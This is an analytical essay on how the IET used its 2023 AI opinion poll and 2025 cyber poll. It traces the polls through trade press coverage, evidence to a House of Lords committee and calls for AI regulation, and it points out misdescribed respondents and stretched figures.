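The IET published its AI poll on 26 October 2023, eight days after fieldwork ended and six days before the AI Safety Summit opened. The IET mentioned the summit twice in the press release, both times alongside the finding that 36% of respondents wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. This gave reporters covering the summit a public reaction to use, although none of the published results is about the summit.

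On its campaign page, the IET offers journalists experts on AI in healthcare, digital transformation and defence, but gives no poll figures. The week after the summit, the IET published a blog post that opened with the poll and called for firm rules on AI. The post also quoted the IET's head of policy, Stephanie Baxter, on the summit communique and pointed readers to the campaign page.

In this post and a news item for members, the IET wrote that the surge in AI had left a third of people "fearing the unknown". The closest published result is that 31% felt anxious about what AI could do in the future, but the poll doesn't link their anxiety to the surge. The members' item also omits the 51% who were nervous and the 36% who wanted more regulation, though it includes the IET's call for rules.

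### Coverage of the AI poll

The AI poll seems to have attracted mainly trade and technology outlets. Electronic Specifier's *AI behind three times more daily tasks than we think* reproduces most of the IET's release word for word. It states that the reasons for nervousness came only from nervous people, and it keeps the note on the pollster, dates and sample. It cuts the quotation that introduced Katragadda, the IET president, but keeps the next one, which begins "He continued". Since the release was edited so little, probably nobody asked the IET where "three times" came from.

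*Ethics in AI*, in the construction trade publication PBC Today, also keeps the bases and the method note. It ends with the IET's contact details, so the IET probably supplied the text. The article calls the release a "report", which could lead readers to expect a fuller document. It also prints Katragadda's call for rules on training data without his name or quotation marks, so readers could mistake his opinion for a conclusion of the research.

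TechRound rewrote the story and slightly changed its meaning by reporting that concerns about privacy (36%) and fears of mass unemployment (39%) "feed this apprehension" among the uneasy 51%. The IET had listed those two worries separately from the reasons nervous people gave. All three outlets repeat the "three times" claim as fact, but they share one source, so their agreement doesn't make it more likely to be true.

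The bigger problem was that the IET's AI release came without a list of results showing the statements people had responded to, so even a journalist who kept every caveat couldn't tell readers what people had been asked. The IET did publish such a list with its password poll in May 2024. When The Independent reported that 65% were scared of being hacked, anyone could check the list and see that 23% strongly agreed with the statement and 42% only somewhat agreed.

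### Coverage of the cyber poll

The 2025 cyber poll reached far more people, according to the IET. The IET lists Sky News Radio, LBC News, BBC Three Counties, "over 500 local stations" and The Engineer's website. The local stations probably didn't produce 500 separate stories, because radio stations share material. For example, when LBC News covered the IET's engineering awards two months later, the IET says the item also went to LBC, Smooth Radio Chill, Heart London and Radio X.

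In *Teesside cybercrime expert urges people to be vigilant after record attacks*, Liu (2025) interviewed Jayne Black, an IET policy manager from Teesside. The article reports that one in three adults "have already seen record levels of hacking attempts this year". On its campaign page, the IET instead writes that one in three say they have seen more hacking than ever before. News of attacks on Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover could create that impression even in people whom no hacker had targeted.

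Avery's story for a community radio station, *time to be vigilant as cybercrime surges*, has the same sentence about record levels, so the wording almost certainly came from the IET. Both stories also give a rate of about one incident a minute, which comes from official data, not the poll. Liu quotes several of the poll's percentages without giving its sample size, pollster or dates.

Two more figures from the password poll add to the doubt that alarm was growing. The share who feared being hacked fell from 65% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, and the share who thought hackers were becoming more inventive fell from 84% to 74%. The campaign page mentions the 2024 poll, but only for its results on passwords.

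### The 29% figure in evidence to Parliament

The AI poll appeared in policy documents for longer than it did in the news. In 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into why small and medium-sized firms in AI and creative technology struggle to grow. UK Parliament's *Scaling up* gives 16 October as the deadline for evidence, and the IET's submission is dated the day before.

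The submission cites the poll's finding that 29% of people wished there was more information about how AI works and how to use it. The same figure appears in an undated IET response to a consultation on the EU's AI Act, and in the IET's *Use of AI in government*, also undated. It appears again in an article for The Engineer from early 2025 by Graham Herries, then chair of the IET's Digital Futures Policy Centre. Herries, in *AI plan is welcome but has blind spots*, was responding to the government's new plan for AI. The descriptions of the poll vary:

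| Text | Who answered | What the IET reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 press release | "nationally representative consumers" | Over a quarter (29%) wished there was more information |
| Lords evidence, introduction | "engineering employers" | 29% had concerns about unclear information and lack of skills; "over a quarter of people" wanted to be better informed |
| Lords evidence, answer on small firms | "those surveyed" | 29% had concerns about lack of information, skills and confidence; over a quarter wished there was more information |
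| AI Act response | "those surveyed" | Same as the answer on small firms |
| *Use of AI in government* | "those surveyed" | Same as the answer on small firms |
| Herries's article | "respondents surveyed" | "Nearly 30%" felt a lack of information and confidence; over a quarter wished there was more information |

The Lords evidence wrongly describes the respondents as "engineering employers". The IET names the 2023 release as its source, and that poll sampled the general public. The most likely explanation is that the IET confused the poll with its digital skills survey, which the same submission cites and which did question engineering employers. The AI Act response has a lower file number (1224) than the Lords evidence (1226). If the IET numbers its documents in order, someone added "engineering employers" to a passage that didn't previously contain this mistake.

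The IET also appears to have reported one result as two. The release has a single sentence about concerns over information, skills and confidence, and its only percentage is for people who wished they had more information. The later texts use the 29% for the concerns and "over a quarter" for the wish for information. Since 29% is over a quarter, these are probably the same people. Herries's version makes this harder to notice by rounding the number both up to "nearly 30%" and down to "over a quarter" in the same sentence. The poll may have had two questions with similar results, but nothing in the release suggests this.

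The Lords evidence also makes a causal claim, that people lack confidence to use AI "as a result" of poor information and skills. The published results contain no separate figure for confidence and no test of what causes it. Wanting more information also doesn't necessarily mean low confidence, since someone who uses AI every day may be curious about how it works.

The IET then uses the figure to answer the committee's question about the barriers small firms face in scaling up in AI. Public interest in learning more about AI is not evidence of what holds small firms back. Even a real survey of engineering employers would only partly have answered the question, because the inquiry was about firms that work in AI and creative technology, while most engineering employers are customers for AI. The IET's digital skills survey was more relevant. It found that smaller firms were less likely to have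 a digital skills strategy, a finding the IET cites elsewhere in the submission.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) is a better source for this kind of argument because it asked businesses directly what barriers they face in adopting AI.

Another misleading figure in the Lords evidence is the IET's claim that "50% of countries surveyed" had increased their use of AI to support sustainability. In its green skills survey, AI was among employers' three most common technological changes in five of the ten countries. Use may also have grown in the other five, which include the UK. The AI Act response describes the top-three result correctly.

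The IET doesn't seem to have corrected the evidence. Parliament's copy and the IET's own copy, *Scaling up*, both still have "engineering employers". The IET's web page summarising the submission, also called *Scaling up* (2024), has no correction either. Parliament doesn't list the IET as a witness at any of the committee's four sessions between 19 November and 10 December 2024, so the committee had little opportunity to question the figure in public.

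The committee published its final report, *AI and creative technology scaleups* (2025), on 3 February 2025. It is unclear whether the report uses the 29% figure, but the committee was mainly concerned with other problems. Its announcement, *UK risks becoming an 'incubator economy'* (2025), warned that British technology companies were moving abroad or selling to foreign buyers. Computer Weekly adds that the report criticised a complicated "spaghetti" of government schemes. Neither problem has much to do with what consumers know about AI, so the mistake probably did little harm to the inquiry. It does matter for the IET, because the IET tells Parliament in the document containing the mistake that its advice is evidence-based.

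### From the poll to demands for regulation

In the 2023 release, Katragadda called for "firm rules on which data can and cannot be used to train AI systems". None of the published results is about training data, so it is unclear whether the 36% who wanted the government to do more would support such rules. They could have wanted labels on AI images, limits on facial recognition or protection for jobs. Rules on training data would do little about most of the worries nervous people reported, such as not knowing who controls AI or being unable to spot fakes. They could help with privacy if they kept personal data out of AI models.

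The IET's demand has also changed, while its justification has stayed almost the same. In the release, the IET calls rules on training data "fundamental to maintaining public trust". On the campaign page, it uses the same words to argue for rules on the use of AI in general, covering transparency, robustness, bias, privacy and security. In the AI Act response and *Use of AI in government*, it uses them to argue for a regulatory body that could punish misuse. A government could adopt all of these measures, but the poll gives no reason to prefer one over another.

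The cyber poll better supports the demand the IET based on it. Over a third of respondents didn't know what to do after a hack, which is a reason for the public awareness campaign the IET asked the Treasury to fund. But the poll can't show that a campaign would work. As evidence that it would, the IET cites research by the innovation charity Nesta, which estimates that mass campaigns can bring the government £300 million a year. Those campaigns promote healthy eating, and there is no obvious reason to expect a similar return from advice on passwords.

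The IET's argument for regulating AI, which doesn't depend on a poll, is that AI will bring economic and social benefits only if people trust it enough to use it. It says people will trust AI only if clear rules keep it safe and they know those rules exist. The IET therefore wants the government to regulate AI and discuss it openly with the public. The PBC Today article compares this with civil engineering, where people trust bridges because they know engineers follow strict standards.

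The weakest part of the argument is the link between trust and use. Half of Britons now use AI every week despite their concerns, so people evidently don't need much trust to start using it. They may still refuse to rely on it for a medical diagnosis, where a mistake would do more harm. The bridge comparison is also incomplete, since most people have never read a bridge standard and trust bridges mainly because they rarely fall down. On that view, regulation earns trust slowly, by preventing accidents. Preventing accidents is a good reason to regulate even if public opinion never changes, and engineers are well placed to make that case.

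Several arguments in Herries's article rest on knowledge of how engineering projects go wrong, and the 29% figure doesn't support them. He warns that too much information about an AI product, including its limitations, gets lost between its developers and its users. He also wants safety assessments to cover financial harm and mental health as well as physical injury.

The IET has often made arguments about AI without mentioning the polls. Its press response to the government's plan quotes Herries at length but cites no survey. Herries says "employers are telling us" industry lacks the skills to take advantage of AI, which Baxter had said in almost the same words in November 2023. The employer surveys give this claim some support, although only about 16% of employers reported an unmet need for AI skills in 2022.

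The IET's *Leading with intelligence*, a paper on AI led by Katragadda, doesn't cite the polls either. It summarises nine webinars held between May and July 2024, with participants from 18 countries. Some of the views in it are more sceptical of regulation than those in the press release, including a warning that a "straitjacket of regulations" could stifle innovation. One suggestion is to build automatic updates into technology laws, because some regulations go unchanged for 50 years.

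The paper also treats public fear differently. The 2023 release cites people's nervousness as one reason for government action. The paper attributes mistrust and anxiety partly to misinformation on social media, and argues that the public needs "accurate messages" about AI. One stated aim of the Digital Futures Policy Centre is for laws to be guided by engineers, "not by ill-informed fears". Both positions are reasonable if some fears are justified and others aren't. The paper describes deepfakes as a growing concern and predicts that some people will lose their jobs to AI, so the IET's own experts shared at least two of the worries in its poll.
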